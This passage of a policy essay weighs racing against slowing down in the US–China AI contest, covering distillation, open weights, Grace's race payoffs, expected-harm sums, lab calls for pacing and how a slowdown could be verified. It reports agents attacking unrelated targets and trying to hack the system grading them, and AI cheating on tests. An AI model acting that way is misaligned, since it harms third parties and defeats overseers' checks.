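Others think distillation explains much less. Lambert points out that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving its predecessor's base model far more practice on tasks, and a lab can't copy the practice environments, or the systems that run them, from a rival's answers. He adds that American data companies are reportedly selling such material to Chinese labs. The commentator She Zongming (2026) offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had tightened their defences. This shows less than he suggests, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

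During a pause, Chinese labs could catch up with American labs more easily than they could overtake them. They could still study the American models already on the market and the research already published. But once they caught up, they would have to find the next advance themselves, with about a tenth of the computing power of American labs.

Chinese labs might catch up. DeepSeek has devised its own training methods, and labs with scarce resources have more reason to find efficient ones. Forecasts conflict, though. When scaling01 extended the trends in July, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on one popular index but never did on Epoch's. The accelerationist argument also assumes that China would take the lead, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it could catch up.

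### How much is a short lead worth?

The short gap that undermines the 2023 reply also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese labs reproduce each American advance within three to nine months, an American company that races gains a lead of only months. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced a model that, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not test hacking, so Amodei may still have been right, but a lead of six to 12 months is not the "absolute global dominance" that Andreessen wants.

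A lead of a few months is still useful. AISI describes the gap in cybersecurity as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. With such tools, attackers could exploit weaknesses before users receive the fixes. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch report that, in an offline test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

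A short lead would be far more valuable if it could grow. Leading companies can use their best models for AI research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter much more within a few years, perhaps enough to widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. Losing three months just before that point could greatly weaken America's position. This is the best argument for protecting a small lead, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's view. But many safety advocates fear AI that rapidly improves AI more than anything else, and Alexander's surgical pause would come at the start of that process. Both sides therefore want America to be ahead at that point, whether to press on or to have the option of stopping.

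### Do open weights help China?

Chinese labs can also use the open-weight models that Verdon, Andreessen and Horowitz favour. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor their use or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

But the best open models are currently Chinese. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's count, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese labs would learn little from it, while American labs can study whatever Moonshot and Z.ai publish.

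The accelerationists' better argument is about customers. Many companies don't need the best model, and Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that a cheaper one can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If Americans publish no good models, those companies will build on Chinese ones, and programmers around the world will get used to Chinese tools. Midha's point about WhatsApp in India, that people choose American products when they are the best, favours China here.

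It is less clear how much power this would give Beijing. A company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't change it or switch it off. Lambert usually runs open models through American hosting firms. China gains prestige, and perhaps a say in technical standards, but less control than it would have over a telephone network it built and maintained. American open models would give the United States equally limited control over other countries.

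Chinese labs may not keep releasing open models, either. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the rise of open models in China to the months after the 2022 export controls and the launch of ChatGPT, when Chinese labs were scrambling to catch up. Companies have more reason to give their work away when they are behind than when they are ahead. Alibaba has already shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

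The answer for American companies therefore depends on which models they publish. Releasing a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro would give Chinese labs little and might win back some users. But if the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in December, were released, China could match America's best public model as soon as it downloaded them, which no proposed pause would allow.

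## Is a Chinese victory worse than uncontrolled AI, and could both countries slow down?

A lead over China is worth having only if someone still controls the AI when the race ends. Safety advocates doubt that anyone would. This is their main objection to the premise that a Chinese lead is worse than the risks a slowdown would reduce.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in March 2023 that nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, AI that is super-powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. This was wrong as a prediction about the next few models, because American companies went on to train many systems more powerful than GPT-4 and earned a great deal from them. The argument is more convincing for AI far more capable than people, usually called superintelligence.

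Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, made that case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it, so the country that finished first would own the AI without being able to direct it. If the system had its own goals, people trying to control it would be competing against something faster and better at planning. Even an obedient system would do too much, too quickly, for its owners to follow, so their orders would determine less and less of what it did. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.

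In June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen. He granted that Chinese dominance would be very bad, but complained that Andreessen never engages with misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a small advantage in AI models doesn't by itself outweigh factories, energy, alliances and armies. He asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The danger of a Chinese victory and the danger of losing control of AI do tend to grow together. But AI could at some stage be strong enough to decide a war and still follow instructions, and that stage is what worries the people who fear China most.

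### When is a race worth winning?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compared several kinds of race three months before the pause letter. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who has them when the other doesn't takes ten units from the loser. In her "suicide race", everybody loses ten units if anybody builds. A third game has a 50 per cent chance of that ruin, and otherwise works like the arms race. One player's payoffs are:

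| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever its rival does, a country does better to build AI in the arms race and not to build it in the suicide race. When the odds of ruin are even, its best choice is to do what its rival does.

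The same payoffs give two cut-offs for the chance of ruin, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding back together if *p* is below 45 per cent. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats the −10 from holding back if *p* is below 90 per cent. Between the two cut-offs, both players gain from holding back together, but neither gains from doing so alone.

Grace made up the numbers, as she says, and she scores ruin as no worse than defeat. If ruin counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, the lower cut-off falls to about 8 per cent. The upper cut-off stays at 90 per cent, because in this game one reckless builder is as dangerous as two. So over a wide range of risks, slowing down together is the better choice in the game, but if the rival refuses, racing is better.

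In another of her models, safety research spreads, which weakens that second result. The model assumes that the rival puts everything into speed and that half of one side's safety work also protects the other. Going from no safety work to full safety work cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, and unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The best policy is still to put everything into safety, because a half-safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of one's own. Grace thinks her models are probably not very good, and this one depends on the rival using the research. Chinese labs can read what American labs publish, but they would still have to spend time and computing power applying it.

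### A worked example

A simpler sum isolates the comparison between China and loss of control. The figures are purely illustrative, and the two harms are exclusive, so that either people lose control of AI or China dominates through it, never both. Suppose that racing raises the chance of loss of control from 5 to 10 per cent and cuts the chance of Chinese dominance from 40 to 20 per cent. Let *L* be the harm from loss of control and *D* the harm from Chinese dominance:

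expected harm if America slows = 0.05*L* + 0.40*D*

expected harm if America races = 0.10*L* + 0.20*D*

Racing is better if 0.20*D* is greater than 0.05*L*, which means that Chinese dominance must be more than a quarter as bad as loss of control. In general, racing is better if:

*D* ÷ *L* > added risk of loss of control ÷ reduction in the risk of Chinese dominance

Whether Chinese dominance is a quarter as bad depends largely on how long it would last. Extinction would kill Chinese and Americans alike and be permanent, whereas empires eventually fall. But a government with superhuman surveillance might never fall, and Grace says some of her friends fear that a foolish winner would lock in bad values. She replies that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal have a similar chance of a good future. That seems too generous to a one-party state, although surviving under a bad government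 leaves more room for improvement than extinction does.

The probabilities matter just as much. If racing gains America only a few months and cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by five points instead of 20, racing makes sense only if dominance is worse than loss of control. But a careless Chinese lab could lose control of its own AI while America waits. If slowing down leaves the risk of loss of control at 8 per cent rather than 5, dominance has to be only a tenth as bad as loss of control, rather than a quarter, to justify racing.

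Andreessen puts the added risk of losing control of AI near zero. If it is a hundredth of a percentage point, Chinese dominance needs to be only one two-thousandth as bad as loss of control to justify racing, so anyone who dislikes Chinese dominance at all should race. His conclusion follows from that risk estimate, so he has to defend it.

Verdon won't give a probability of doom. He told Fridman that such estimates are sloppy, because people evolved to imagine frightening futures and because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Without a probability, we can't calculate the ratio or use the sum to choose between racing and slowing. Verdon does say that concentrated power leading to authoritarian control has a "much higher likelihood" than the scenarios he associates with the Terminator films, but that ranking isn't enough to settle the choice. In the example, Chinese dominance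 is the more likely harm whether or not America races, and the answer still depends on how bad each harm is and how much racing changes its probability.

His point about chaos also proves less than he wants, because estimating a risk doesn't require predicting every step that leads to it. People can say that July in New York will probably be warmer than January, even though they can't forecast the weather there on a particular day next year.

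### Can AI have goals, and will markets make it safe?

Andreessen bases his near-zero estimate on the claim that AI has no goals of its own. He argues that evolution gave living things a drive to survive, but people build, own and control AI, so it won't develop a motive to kill anyone. Safety advocates reply that a system can be dangerous without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a capable system could use harmful means to complete them.

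In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this, and it may be wrong. But the incident is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's argument, because people had built and owned those agents and did not control them.

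Verdon trusts the market to make AI reliable. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and developers will compete to make reliable ones. He compares this to how people turned wolves into dogs. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation, and Verdon answered that this is why society needs free speech.

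Free speech won't help much if the AI misleads the people testing it. Buyers choose partly on test results, so a system that cheats on tests can win customers without being reliable. Wolf breeders could survive a bad animal and try again, which may not be possible after an AI disaster. No company could pay damages for a global catastrophe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who thinks competition by default rewards whichever company or country will accept the most risk.

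Verdon was partly right when he predicted in 2023 that independent auditing firms would appear without regulation, because customers would want proof of reliability. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that companies will control this access until they publish firm commitments (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei wants governments to require such access.

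### The labs ask for a way to slow down

By then many people inside the leading labs wanted the option of a joint slowdown. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon do AI research itself, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

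The letter's signatories made up only about 4 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included many senior people. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the China argument hardly applies to it. America would lose no time to China by working out how a joint slowdown could work. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought that the United States and China would be enough to start with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the letter decent progress but complained that it understated the danger. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop.

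On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

Opponents replied with the arguments they had used in 2023. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture and told the labs to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would decide how fast everybody may go. His objection resembles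 Verdon's fear of a cartel and is the best of the three, because Amodei wants the government to help rival companies coordinate in ways that competition law may forbid. But an OpenAI employee with accelerationist sympathies, who posts as viemccoy, signed the July letter and promised his "accelerationist followers" that he would fight against a permanent pause.

Amodei himself accepts part of the China argument. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China. So the dispute among American AI companies in late 2026 was mostly about how much to slow down, and hardly anyone running a leading lab proposed stopping.

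### What has China said and done?

Some prominent Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote a 2023 paper with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on the risks of rapid AI progress. In March 2024 he and other Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and called for red lines, including a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

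The Chinese government has moved more cautiously. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A year later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xi visited Washington and said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits regularly and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of these steps obliges China to train smaller models or release them later.

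Beijing had rejected Amodei's plan less than two weeks before the summit. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who see the plan as a way to turn a short lead into a lasting one. It also quotes Sacks with approval and points out that Anthropic had just disclosed plans for a huge share sale and had not slowed its own work.

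This was a poor test of whether China would accept a fair deal. As Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. If both countries slow by the same amount, America keeps its lead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. It would probably want something in return, and chips are the obvious offer. Amodei's refusal to trade them may be sensible, since China could use them to race if the deal collapsed, but it leaves Beijing with little to gain except safety.

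Beijing might still value safety. Grace argues that every rational government should fear losing power to machines whose goals it can't check, and the Chinese Communist Party cares about control more than most. She also points out that if only China is keeping America from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown, because America would accept. China has restrained a valuable technology before. It imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, although no treaty required it to. But gene-edited babies offer no advantage in a war, so the precedent is limited.

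### How would anyone check?

Verdon expects both countries to keep developing AI in secret after a deal to slow down. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. According to a Fudan University commentary, Anthropic also made a pause conditional on effective verification and on well-resourced labs in several countries stopping together, in June 2026.

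Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the two countries don't trust each other. The location of the computers is the easiest thing to check, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and a giant data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

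Finding out what the computers are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. According to one MIRI result that Mowshowitz passes on, an inspector can reproduce a model's internal calculations bit for bit if the lab reports enough detail. The inspector could therefore rerun a random sample of the declared work and check whether the numbers match. This would catch a lab that lied about a declared computer, but it wouldn't find undeclared computers or stop researchers from discovering more efficient methods with modest equipment. With an American lead of only months, inspectors would also have to catch violations quickly.

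Amodei thinks the two countries could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a full pause hardest. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but there is no agreed unit for measuring an AI model's capability.

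On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The labs could raise the limits as safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman warn, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Aguirre had argued much the same a year earlier.

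To measure capability, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *q*)

Here *q* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A better model has a lower perplexity. If *q* is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

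Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, welcomed the idea in December but had doubts about using perplexity as the measure. He argued that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities and that labs could game it. A limit based on it could also push labs towards post-training, the practice a model gets after it has learned to predict text. A deal with China that limited the perplexity of base models would have missed the improvement in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came from extra post-training. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. That would be harder to game, but American and Chinese officials would have to agree on every test and let outsiders run it on models that both countries guard closely.
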